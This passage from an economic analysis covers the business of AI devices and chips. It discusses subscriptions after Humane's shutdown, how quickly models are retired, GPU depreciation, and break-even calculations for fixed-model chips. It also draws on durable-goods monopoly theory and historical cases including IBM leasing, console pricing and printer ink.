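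Most early buyers got nothing back for the device. Digital Trends quotes Humane's terms, which limited refunds to Pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024 and required owners to apply by 27 February. Humane did promise to refund subscription fees paid for the period after the shutdown. A customer who bought one of the first Pins and kept it until the shutdown paid about $940 for ten months of use.

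HP had good reasons not to support Humane's Pin. Consumer Reports explains that someone has to keep paying for a connected device's cloud servers, app updates and security. HP also bought Humane's assets rather than the company, which gave it a stronger legal argument that it owed nothing to the Pin's owners.

The case is weak evidence that people won't pay monthly for an AI device, because the product they rejected was bad. It is much better evidence of what happens to buyers when a device depends entirely on its seller's servers.

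### Paying for hardware the buyer already owns

Many people dislike paying every month to use something already in their car or on their desk. When Musk announced the end of one-time FSD purchases, some customers replied "You will own nothing and be happy", as Bove reported in *Customers lament Tesla’s move toward monthly fees for self-driving cars* (2026). They also had a practical complaint, because someone who planned to keep a car for ten years would have paid less with a one-time purchase.

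So far the resentment has not stopped Tesla from gaining FSD users. It added 460,000 in the two quarters after March 2026, when new customers in its main market could no longer buy the software outright. General Motors also sells driver assistance by subscription. InsideEVs reported that Tesla had nearly twice as many users as General Motors at the end of 2025, which implies General Motors had more than half a million.

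A subscription also benefits some buyers, who can try FSD for $99 and cancel if they dislike it instead of risking $8,000 at the old price. But Tesla's figures don't show how many people cancel after a few months. The total can grow for a while even if many subscribers leave, particularly when most new cars in North America come with the software.

Sellers could avoid some of the resentment by offering both a one-time price and a subscription, as Nvidia does with AI Enterprise. But they would lose some future income from their most loyal customers, who are the most likely to choose the one-time price.

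### Free alternatives

A subscription for a model is hard to sell when customers can run a similar open-weight model for free. Nvidia faces this problem with AI Enterprise, since some customers don't need NIM.

Supporters of subscriptions can reply that customers are often buying something other than the model. A bank may be willing to pay $4,500 a year to have someone else test the software, fix security problems and answer the phone, because it would lose far more if its system failed. The argument is less convincing for a person who wants a phone to summarise a few emails.

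Tesla is better protected than Nvidia or the phone makers because its customers have no practical way to install another company's driving software. A gadget maker could copy this by preventing owners from loading other models. But this would make the gadget less attractive, especially if a phone could do the same job with a free app.

### Devices that lose their service

Humane's customers lost nearly everything the Pin could do because the company went out of business. A seller could reduce this risk by putting a small model on the device, so basic functions keep working without the servers. The owner would still lose updates and harder tasks.

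The seller could also set money aside to keep the service running. But at $4 a month, guaranteeing two more years would cost $96 per device, almost all of the $100 profit in the original example. A large company can fund such a guarantee from its general income, but a start-up that needs the money to survive probably can't.

Owners can sometimes keep a service running after the company closes. When the smartwatch maker Pebble closed in 2016, volunteers built replacement servers, and they charge a small monthly fee for features that cost money to provide, such as weather and dictation. An AI device that needed a large cloud model would cost more to keep running, but owners could connect it to any suitable open-weight model if the company had published the device's software.

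A device can also fall behind while its seller is still in business. Many older Teslas contain the HW3 computer, which is too weak for the newest versions of FSD. Musk acknowledged in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace it for people who had bought FSD. Lambert reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) that in October 2026 a question about those upgrades was among the five most popular that shareholders had submitted for the call, but Tesla did not answer it.

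If a new computer cost Tesla $1,000 to supply and fit, it would use up ten months of a subscriber's fees. Tesla could avoid the expense by charging for the upgrade or by giving older cars a smaller model, but customers who expected updates for the life of the car would have reason to complain. The seller has to decide at the start how much spare memory and processing power to build in for models that do not exist yet.

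## How long models and chips stay worth using

Device makers deciding how much spare memory to include and buyers considering a fixed-model chip must guess how soon a model will be outdated. Developers now release better models every few months. Many users keep a model longer than that, but its developer usually withdraws it 12 to 16 months after release. Large cloud companies, by comparison, expect their programmable chips to last five or six years.

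### How often better models appear

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and seven newer versions of its main model in the next 15 months, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. The gaps between releases averaged 67 days and ranged from 29 to 97. Google released its cheaper Flash models even faster in 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out nine weeks after 3.5, 3.7 followed 23 days later, and 3.8 came 20 days after that.

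Some of these releases were minor, so the dates alone don't show how far an old model falls behind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases, reaching 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

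The scale also predicts a model's time horizon fairly well. The time horizon is the length of task the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A year's improvement of 0.55 units makes the time horizon 7.6 times as long, so if a model frozen today can do one-hour jobs, the best models a year later should be able to do jobs of nearly eight hours. Ho and colleagues also found that progress had roughly doubled in speed since April 2024. At the faster rate, the best models' time horizon after a year would be almost 13 times that of the frozen model.

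### Progress at the same size or cost

The largest models don't fit on one fixed-model chip, so a fairer comparison is between an old chip and a new model of similar size or cost. The new model can still be better because of algorithmic progress, meaning design and training methods that give better results from the same amount of computing.

Ho and colleagues estimated how much ability comes from computing alone by comparing models within families of Llama models, which Meta had trained in the same way with different amounts of computing. They credited the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. They estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a sixth each year. With the same training budget, a developer could therefore make a model about 0.3 units better after a year, which triples the time horizon. But the estimate is very uncertain. Depending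 on the Llama family used, the yearly reduction in computing could be anywhere from none to 50-fold.

The cost of running a model matters more to a chip's owner than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of the previous year's price. Some of the drop came from cheaper hardware and competition, but better methods alone cut the computing needed to about a third each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined this result with three estimates based on training and put the yearly efficiency gain at 2.5 times.

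The number of weights also matters for a fixed-model chip because each one takes up silicon. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) reports that the number needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a new model would need only a twelfth as many after a year. A much smaller chip could then match the performance of Taalas's HC1 with about 650 million weights instead of 8 billion.

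MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It tracks the models that reach each level of ability with the least training. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, objected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The developers of those two models had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looked efficient by comparison.

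Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the prices charged to customers changed much more slowly. After adjusting for quality, the list price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. All of that fall came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price. The prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly improvement | Range |
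|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list price per token | 1.7 times | 1.1–2.4 |
| Tadepalli | Computing for a fixed task | 2.5 times | 1.5–7.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed test score | – | 5–10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training needed for a fixed ability | 6 times | 1–50 |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Weights needed for a fixed test score | 12 times | – |
| MIRI | Training needed to catch up with an earlier model | – | 16–60 |

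The research group Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 each year. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all after adjusting for quality, but the data covered too few models to test Epoch's estimate.

Tadepalli's figure is probably the most useful for a chip buyer, because it comes closest to measuring how much less computing a newer model needs for the same job. Even this figure may be too high if newer models saw the test questions during training. Zhu found signs consistent with that problem in six of the nine main tests that could be checked.

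Old models fall behind faster in reasoning than in factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models on factual questions. If factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning, models of the same size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year. The actual gain was less than two points, too small to distinguish from zero. A new model therefore stores about as many facts as an old one of the same size, although some are more recent. A frozen model would fall only slightly behind newer ones in a job that mostly needs long-established facts, but much further behind in one that needs reasoning.

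### How long people keep using old models

Developers rarely publish how many people use each model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after the model's release, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to AI CERTs. That would be around 800,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users. But many people use whatever model an app gives them, so the figure partly reflects OpenAI's choice of default.

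Businesses that build software around a model probably switch more slowly. They have tested its answers and may have adjusted it for their own work, and they would have to repeat much of that effort for a new version. AI Central's *Hardwired* argues that such businesses often stay with one version for months or years, but gives no usage figures. Google's behaviour fits this argument. In September 2026, when the main Gemini 2.5 models were 15 months old, it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new customers but continued to serve existing users.

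The same model can also last longer in one product than in another. According to its release notes, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from the Codex coding tool in August 2026 for people signed in through ChatGPT, less than six months after the model's release. Developers could still pay to use it directly.

### When developers withdraw a model

Retirement dates are much easier to find. The table uses endoflife.date for OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* for Claude, and Google's pages, including Google Cloud's *Model versions*, for Gemini. Claude's starting dates are the ones in the models' technical names, which can be a few days before release.

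| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 32 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
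| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 2 |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic now have shorter lives than they did a few years ago. In an extreme case, Google began sending customers' requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 instead, eight weeks after releasing 3.7.

OpenAI normally gives customers at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models, and sometimes sells dedicated capacity to those who want to keep using them after that. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. Another company may also keep a model available for longer than its developer does. For example, Microsoft plans to offer GPT-5 until February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date.

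A model can still be useful when its developer withdraws it. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. A fixed-model chip can't run the new model, so its owner has no such reason to switch it off. The owner can keep using it as long as its answers are worth more than the electricity and space it needs. Sellers of these chips therefore can't expect customers to buy again just because a model has been retired.

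### How long companies expect GPUs to last

Nvidia used to announce a new generation of data-centre GPUs about every two years: the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 in March 2024. Since then it has aimed for a new generation or a major update every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips seem to have improved more at running agents than their computing speed suggests, which makes older chips less attractive for that work.

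Even so, cloud companies assume that their machines will be useful for several generations. They spread the cost of each machine over its expected life, which is called depreciation. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous reference page, says the three largest cloud companies raised the expected life of their servers from three or four years to six between 2020 and 2023. Amazon then cut it to five for some of its equipment from January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Amazon cited the faster pace of AI development. Meta raised its estimate from five years to five and a half on the same date.

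The number of years a company assumes a chip will last has a large effect on its reported profits. A $30,000 GPU adds $5,000 a year to expenses if its cost is spread over six years, but $10,000 a year if it is spread over three. If the company assumes six years and the chip is worthless after three, it will have overstated its profits by $15,000 and will have to record that loss all at once.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that five or six years is too long an estimate of an AI chip's useful life. Data centre operators with limited electricity have a strong reason to replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. The old chips are also hard to sell, because a buyer needs a data centre with power, cooling and skilled staff. Most companies with such a data centre already own GPUs, so they may all be trying to sell their old ones at the same time.

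### What older GPUs earn

So far, older GPUs have held their value better than this argument predicts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the higher price, an H100 brings in about $20,600 a year before running costs, four years after Nvidia announced the design.

A separate SemiAnalysis index, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, put the H100 at $2.82 an hour and the newer B200 at $3.68 in spring 2026. The H100 was only 23% cheaper to rent, although it does less than half as many calculations per second. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise as AI demand* gives a much higher price for the B200, $5.50 to $5.80, but also reports that rents were rising. Even the A100, by then about six years old, was reportedly becoming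 more expensive to rent.

The trend in resale prices is less clear. An index from the company Barkr, which compares the same models over time, shows used GPUs selling for 18% more in March 2026 than in July 2024. However, Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, and that their price then fell sharply. Barkr's index covers many kinds of GPU, so it could rise even if H100 prices fell.

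These prices make a life of five or six years look reasonable, but they come from a shortage. Customers who can't get a B200 will pay well for an H100. If supply catches up with demand, the Princeton argument could still prove right. Rents are also high partly because GPUs are programmable, so an old one can run a model released this week. Owners of fixed-model chips would benefit from a shortage only if customers still wanted the built-in model.

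### The break-even life

A buyer can compare the two kinds of chip by their cost per token. Ignoring electricity, this is the chip's price divided by all the tokens it produces before the owner stops using it. A fixed-model chip is at least as cheap per token if:

fixed-model chip's life ≥ programmable chip's life × price ratio ÷ output ratio

The price ratio is the fixed-model chip's price divided by the programmable chip's. The output ratio compares the tokens the two chips actually produce in a year. If a programmable chip lasts five years, and a fixed-model chip costs the same but produces ten times as many tokens a year, the fixed-model chip needs to last only six months to match its total output.

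| Price ratio | Output ratio | Life needed to match five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 months |
| 1 | 3 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 months |

A life of six months is realistic, since most models in the retirement table were available for at least a year. A customer who wants a recent model can't count on 20 months as readily, but one who uses the chip to transcribe phone calls may easily use it for that long.

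The bottom two rows matter because a GPU serving many people at once may produce as many tokens as an HC1. The fixed-model chip then has to be cheaper, and one that costs a tenth as much as the GPU needs only six months of use.

Output also depends on demand. If customers use only a tenth of the capacity of a chip that is ten times as fast, the output ratio falls to 1 and the chip has to last five years. At 17,000 tokens a second, an HC1 could serve about 147,000 people who each used 10,000 tokens a day. Each of them would use it for about 0.6 seconds a day. A large online service could use all of that capacity, but a phone or washing machine never would. In those devices, quick answers, privacy or longer battery life would have to justify the chip's price.

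GPUs also become more competitive over time, because their owners can load newer, more efficient models. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold efficiency gains a year, a tenfold lead for the fixed-model chip shrinks to fourfold after one year and 1.6-fold after two, and disappears after two and a half. Buyers who replace the chip every six months avoid most of this loss, because each new chip contains a newer model.

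### Electricity, resale and easier work

Electricity changes the result only slightly. A 700-watt GPU running constantly for five years uses about $2,450 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 8% of a $30,000 purchase price. A 200-watt fixed-model card with ten times the output would use about $70 of electricity to produce the same number of tokens. If both chips cost $30,000, including electricity shortens the card's break-even life from 6 months to about 5.6.

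The saving is worth much more where a data centre can't get more power. Ignoring the rest of the server, a site could run three and a half 200-watt cards on the power one 700-watt GPU needs. If each card produces as many tokens as the GPU, the site can sell three and a half times as many tokens.

AI Central estimates that running comparable open models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs about 2 cents per million tokens, compared with the 0.75 cents Taalas claims. If nearly all of Taalas's figure is hardware cost, its cost advantage disappears once a card produces less than three-eighths of the tokens the estimate assumes. That could happen if customers leave the card idle or replace it early.

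Resale value favours the GPU. A $30,000 GPU would cost its owner $6,000 a year if kept for five years and then worth nothing, but $4,000 a year if sold for $18,000 after three. To match the GPU's cost per unit of output, a fixed-model chip with the same price, ten times the output and no resale value would then have to last nine months instead of six.

A fixed-model chip may still be useful for a second task. A company could use it for programming for six months and then for sorting emails for two years. If sorting emails is worth a fifth as much per month, those two years add as much value as 4.8 more months of programming, nearly doubling the chip's total value. But small new models will also get better at sorting emails, so the chip may not stay worth using for the full two years.

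An operator that sells the chip's answers faces the same problem. If the price it can charge falls by 40% a year, in line with Zhu's estimate, five years of sales bring in as much as 2.3 years at the original price. If the price falls to a fifth each year, the slowest decline Gundlach and colleagues found, five years bring in as much as 15 months at the original price.

### Who loses if a better model arrives early

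The maker takes the first risk, because it has to order chips before it knows how many will sell. Even with Taalas's two-month turnaround, a maker that started making cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash the day it was released would have had them ready just after Google replaced the model.

Suppose a maker produces 10,000 cards for $300 each and plans to sell them for $600 each, for a profit of $3 million. After it has sold 6,000, a better model comes out and the other 4,000 sell for only $200 each, so its profit falls to $1.4 million. Taalas might be able to reduce this risk by stockpiling partly finished chips and adding the two custom layers only when customers order. It would still need a factory willing to finish them quickly.

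Once the maker sells a card, the buyer bears the risk that its model will become outdated. If someone uses a device for a few minutes a day, its model could be outdated long before they get full value from the device.

If the customer leases the card instead, the leasing company carries the risk and will charge for it. To recover $600 over 12 months, the company needs $50 a month before interest. If three in ten customers return their cards after six months and nobody else wants them, the average lease lasts 10.2 months and the company has to raise the rent to about $59 a month.

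Companies that rent out GPUs carry a similar risk, because they have to find more customers when a one-year contract ends. *GPU Depreciation Curves & Schedule Calculator*, another anonymous site, says lenders usually advance only 50% to 70% of a GPU's current market value for 18 to 36 months and may reassess the value every six months. A fixed-model chip would probably be worse security for a loan, since the lender could sell it only to someone who wanted that model.

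A model's developer may be in the best position to take the risk of ordering fixed-model chips, because it knows when the next version is coming and can keep selling the old one. Anthropic, for example, has said it will not retire its newest models before November 2027. A developer that made such a promise could order chips to last until then, although customers might still leave for a better model sooner.

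## Selling, leasing and whether buyers will pay again

Customers have a reason to replace a product that goes out of date quickly, but also to pay less for it in the first place. Suppose a device is worth $200 a year to its owner and costs $300 to make. If it lasts four years, the maker can charge up to $800 and keep $500. If it lasts two years, the maker can charge only up to $400. Two sales over four years still bring in $800, but the profit falls to $200 because the company has to build the device twice.

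Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, traces this argument to Peter Swan, who showed in the early 1970s that several other economists had been wrong to expect every monopolist to make short-lived products. Swan's reasoning holds as long as the seller can keep its promises about the future. Economists later found that sellers often can't, and that short-lived products can then be profitable.

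### A seller that competes with itself

A durable good lasts for several periods, so the units a company has already sold compete with the ones it wants to sell next. In *Durability and Monopoly*, Coase (1972) illustrated the effect on a monopolist with the example, retold by VoxEU, of a person who owns all the land in the United States. The owner wants to sell part of it at a high price and keep the rest off the market. But once the first buyers have paid, the owner can make more money by selling another piece a little more cheaply, and then another. Buyers who expect this will wait. Coase concluded that if the owner could cut the price quickly enough, nobody would pay more than the competitive price.

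*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow, 1982) turned the idea into a two-period model. A version with production costs shows when making a shorter-lived machine is more profitable. Suppose only one company makes the machine, and customers will pay 100 − q to rent one for a period when q machines are in use. A durable machine lasts both periods. There is no interest, each machine costs 10 to build, and owners can resell machines freely.

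If the company leases its machines, it maximizes its profit by building 47.5 of them and charging a rent of 52.5 in each period. It collects 4,987.5, spends 475 and makes a profit of 4,512.5.

It could earn the same by selling 47.5 machines at 105 each, which is two periods' rent, and then closing its factory. But in the second period it would be tempted to reopen, because it could sell another 21.25 machines at 31.25 each for an extra profit of about 450. The earlier customers would then own machines worth 31.25 instead of 52.5. If they expected this, they would pay only 83.75 at the start.

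Given what buyers expect, the company does best by selling 40 machines at 95 and then 25 more at 35, which earns it 4,025.

A machine that lasts only one period removes the temptation, because no old machines are left to compete with new ones. The company sells 45 in each period at 55 and earns 4,050 in total. But it must build 90 machines, compared with 65 if it sells durable ones and 47.5 if it leases them.

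| Strategy | Profit if a machine costs 0 | Profit if it costs 10 | Profit if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease a durable machine | 5,000 | 4,512.5 | 4,050 |
| Sell a machine that lasts one period | 5,000 | 4,050 | 3,200 |
| Sell a durable machine | 4,500 | 4,025 | 3,600 |

At a unit cost of c, the one-period machine earns (100 − c)²/2 and the durable one earns 2,000 + (100 − c)²/4 when sold. The short life is better only if c is below about 10.6, or about a tenth of what the keenest customer would pay to use the machine for one period. If that customer would pay $1,000 to use a fixed-model card until the next model arrives, the short life is better only if the card costs less than about $106 to make.

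Leasing is better than both whenever machines cost anything to build. The company still owns the old machines, so if it adds more and drives down the rent, it earns less on every machine it owns. Leasing therefore removes the temptation to add too many, and it wastes no machines.

In *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986), Bulow also lets the seller choose what share of its machines will survive into the second period. If a longer life costs nothing extra and each machine costs 10, the seller does best by selling 45 machines, of which 20 survive. Its profit is then 4,150, more than if all or none survived but still well below the profit from leasing. Once machines cost 20 or more, the seller does best by making all of them last.

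Leasing can leave customers with little reason to look after the product, and Bulow mentions car rental as an example. A seller can sometimes get the same benefit as leasing by promising to refund buyers the difference if it cuts its price later. *Durable Good Monopoly*, a set of lecture notes, points out that such a promise is hard to enforce, because the company can offer secret discounts or bring out a better product at the same price.

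### When the new product is better

The machines in the example never improve, but AI models do. Suppose that in the second period a new model raises what customers will pay to 120 − q and makes the old machine worthless. At a unit cost of 10, the company earns 2,025 in the first period and 3,025 in the second, for a total of 5,050, whether it sells or leases. This is more than it could earn without the new model, but if a competitor sells the improved machine first, the company earns only the 2,025 from the first period.

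The old product usually still works when a better one appears, so owners pay only for the improvement, as they do with a subscription for updates. Fishman and Rob (1997), in *Product Durability and Innovations*, add that owners pay only for the improvement's value until the next model arrives.

That can make frequent releases less profitable. Suppose a year of development makes a device worth $20 a year more to its owner. If the company releases a new device every year, each one is worth $20 a year more than the last and stays the newest for one year, so owners will pay $20 to upgrade. If it releases one every two years, each is worth $40 a year more and stays the newest for two years, so owners will pay $80, or $40 for each year. Ignoring interest, the slower schedule brings in twice as much, and the company pays for half as many launches.

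Fishman and Rob conclude that a monopolist that sells its products improves them too slowly. If it rents them out, or makes them wear out sooner, customers have no older product to keep using and will pay for the product's full value each time, so the company has more reason to improve it. When two companies compete, renting leads each to rush out new models before the other and spend too much on development. Selling slows them to a more sensible pace.

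A seller may also damage its own business by improving the product too much. *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision* (Waldman, 1996) considers a company that has already sold many units and now gains from research that makes them less valuable, because their owners become customers again. Early buyers expect this and pay less, so the company earns less profit than if it could have promised to limit that research. In his later survey, Waldman argues that this problem is more realistic than Coase's price cuts. A company can promise steady prices in a contract or build a reputation for them, but a contract about future research is much harder to write.

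Even identical customers can hold out for a low price when they expect a series of upgrades. *Quality, Upgrades, and (the Loss of) Market Power* shows that a monopolist selling to such customers may have to charge very little.

### Upgrade discounts and trade-ins

The seller also has to decide whether to charge existing owners less than new customers. In *Upgrades, Trade-Ins and BuyBacks*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1997) found that the answer depends on how much better the new product is.

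Suppose owners of an old device value the new one at $100, and people who never bought the old one value the new one at $50. If the old device is still worth $80 to its owners, they will pay at most $20 to upgrade. The seller should charge newcomers $50 and let owners upgrade for $20 if they can prove they bought the old device.

If the new device is a big improvement and the old one is worth only $30, owners would pay $70 for the new one. The seller would like to charge them $70 and newcomers $50, but owners can keep quiet about the old device and pay $50, so the seller gets $20 less from each of them. A large jump in model quality may therefore bring owners back without letting the seller charge the full value of the upgrade. A company whose devices are registered online can recognise its old customers more easily, although they can still buy under another name or from another company.

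Fudenberg and Tirole also found that newcomers who value the product less may get the new version while some keener customers keep the old one. This can happen when the new version costs something to make, because upgrading someone who already has a good device may not be worth that cost.

Sellers of products that people can resell, such as textbooks, may do better by buying back old copies so they don't compete with new ones. But buybacks can be less profitable than they look. Hodgson (2023), in *Trade-ins and Transaction Costs in the Market for Used Business Jets*, estimated that manufacturers' buyback offers would raise sales of new jets by 37% if prices stayed the same. Some first-time buyers chose used jets instead, which eliminated 38% of that increase and left a gain of about 23%.

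Resale also affects the price of a new phone, because buyers will want to pay less if they expect the built-in model to make the phone unsaleable within two years.

### How competition changes the result

The two-period example assumes there is only one seller. Suppose instead that by the second period other companies can copy the machine and sell one-period versions at their cost of 10. Nobody can then charge a rent above 10. The original company earns 2,500 whether it leases durable machines or sells them, so leasing no longer has any advantage. If its machines last only one period, it earns 2,025, which is clearly worse than selling durable machines, whereas with only one seller the short life was slightly better.

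Bulow explains why companies with a few competitors may make products last longer. Customers who already own a working machine don't need a new one, so competitors have fewer sales to win. In one of his examples, a machine's cost rises in proportion to how long it lasts, so durable machines are no more or less efficient than short-lived ones. A monopolist makes machines that all fail after one period. With two companies, 60% of each company's machines survive beyond that period, and the share approaches 100% as more companies enter. The companies would all earn more if they could agree to make their products fail sooner.

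Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, showed that Coase's result can fail when there are few buyers and each is large enough to affect the price. Suppose one customer values a machine at 50 per period, another values it at 20, and the machine costs nothing to make. A seller that leases earns at most 100 over two periods, by leasing only to the first customer. A seller that sells can charge the first customer 100 now and the second customer 20 in the next period, earning 120. The first customer gains nothing by waiting, because the seller has no reason to cut the price until that customer has bought. A chip maker with a handful of huge customers is closer to this case than to Coase's.

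Limited factory space also helps a seller keep its price up, because buyers know that the company cannot suddenly flood the market. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) found that even a tiny cost of adding production capacity lets a monopolist keep at least 29.8% of the full monopoly profit. Buyers of AI chips likewise know that supply cannot suddenly jump while TSMC's factories are full.

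### IBM's leases and punched cards

IBM came close to the most profitable plan in the theory. For decades it leased its tabulating machines and computers instead of selling them, and also earned a steady income from the punched cards that held customers' data.

IBM's leases required customers to use IBM punch cards. A business that processed more data needed more cards, so heavy users paid more than light ones for the same machine. IBM told the Supreme Court that badly made cards could jam its machines. But it already let the US government make its own cards in return for 15% more rent, and those cards worked. In 1936 the Court ruled that the requirement was illegal.

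Customers kept buying IBM's cards anyway. By IBM's later account, cards brought in about 20% of its revenue and 30% of its profit in the mid-1950s, so their profit margin was about 1.7 times the margin on everything else. In 1956 IBM settled another government case by agreeing to offer its machines for sale on terms that did not favour leasing. It also agreed to give up card-making capacity if it still had more than half of the national total in 1962.

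Leasing remained the larger part of the business for another two decades. Bulow collected the figures for IBM and for Xerox, which leased copiers.

| Year | IBM: share of revenue from sales | Xerox: share of revenue from sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 27% | 22% |
| 1975 | 32% | 20% |
| 1980 | 42% | 38% |
| 1983 | 58% | 46% |

Both companies moved towards selling as they faced more competition, which Bulow's theory predicts. He is cautious about this evidence because a change in tax law had also made leasing less attractive, and companies sometimes lease to charge heavy users more.

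The business press offered another explanation. Selling more of its machines left IBM freer to introduce new ones often, because customers then took the loss on the old ones. A company that leased out fixed-model chips would take that loss itself, and its chips would become outdated much faster than mainframes did.

Governments have forced several dominant companies to sell as well as lease, but this does not always help. In one of Bulow's examples, customers gain 287.5 when a company has to sell, while the company loses 325, partly because it starts making machines that do not last.

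### Consoles sold at a loss

Game console makers earn repeat income without selling customers new hardware. Evans and colleagues explain that companies have sometimes sold consoles for less than they cost to make and recovered the loss through royalties from game developers.

The losses can be large. When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006, the research company iSuppli estimated that the more expensive version cost about $840 to make. Sony sold it for $599, a loss of about $241 before shipping and advertising. If the royalty were $10 per game, each owner would have had to buy about 24 games for Sony to recover that loss. Costs usually fall over a console's life, but not always enough to make the hardware profitable. A Microsoft executive testified in 2021 that the company had never made a profit on the sale of an Xbox.

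Selling hardware at a loss and earning the money back from later purchases fails when people buy the hardware for another use. Around 2010, a US Air Force laboratory built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, which brought Sony no game royalties. A company that sold AI devices at a loss and hoped to earn the money back from model subscriptions would have the same problem if buyers could load a free model instead.

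Console makers try to prevent this with technical locks that reject unlicensed games. American law allows the locks but does not guarantee that they will keep unlicensed games out. In the early 1990s the game company Accolade copied Sega's code to work out how to make games for the Genesis console, then sold its games without paying for a licence. An appeals court ruled in 1992 that this copying was fair use.

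A console also has to stay the same for years so that developers can write games for many identical machines. The maker wants customers to keep the console and buy more software for it, while a seller of fixed-model devices wants nearly the opposite. The closest match in AI would be a long-lasting device that takes replaceable model cartridges.

### Printers and ink

Printer makers have used a similar plan for decades, selling the printer cheaply and charging a lot for ink or toner. HP's printing division, which gets most of its revenue from supplies, had an operating margin of about 19% in the 2024 financial year, compared with about 6% for HP's personal computer division. HP's chief executive at the time, Enrique Lores, said each printer sold was an investment in the customer, and a bad one if the customer printed little or used another company's ink.

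Other companies responded by refilling used cartridges or making compatible ones. Lexmark put a chip in its toner cartridges so that its printers would reject refills. It then sued a company that sold a replacement chip, but lost an appeal in 2004. Lexmark also sold some cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to let anyone else refill them, and it used its patents against companies that refilled those cartridges. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that a company's patent rights over a product end when the company sells it, whatever the customer promised.

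HP has used software updates to make its printers reject cartridges with other companies' chips. Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million in 2020 for not telling customers clearly about this restriction. Competition also limits the practice, because customers can buy Epson's refillable-tank printers, which cost more upfront but much less to use.

Replaceable model cartridges for AI devices would be harder to copy than ink cartridges. A refill company needs little more than ink and a cheap chip, while Taalas spent about $30 million to produce its first fixed-model chip. But a printer needs new ink to keep printing, whereas an AI device would still work with last year's cartridge, so its maker would have to persuade owners that the new model was worth paying for.

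### AI features and phone upgrades

Phones are the best available test of whether better AI makes people replace their devices sooner. Apple, Samsung and Google have advertised AI features since 2024, and many of those features need a recent phone, but so far people are keeping their phones longer.

An August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults found that people had kept their phones for an average of 32 months, up from 29 a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *The average smartphone lifespan has jumped 10% year-over-year, reaching 32 months*). They had planned to replace them after 20 months. If the number of users stayed constant, the increase from last year would reduce yearly sales by about 9%. The most common reasons for upgrading were faster performance (21.3%) and better battery life (19.2%). The most common iPhones still in use were the iPhone 11 and older models, which can't run Apple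 Intelligence.

Worldwide sales have fallen much more sharply. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts shipments for the quarter at 255.3 million and forecasts no recovery before 2028. Counterpoint and Omdia each estimated a fall of 20%. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to memory prices, which made phones more expensive to build. Manufacturers also cut production of their least profitable phones, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*.

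AI is partly responsible for those prices, because AI data centres need huge amounts of memory and phone makers have to compete for what is left. Gibson (2026), in *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come*, calls the shortage an "AI-led memory crisis". By making phones expensive, AI may so far have done more to delay upgrades than to encourage them.

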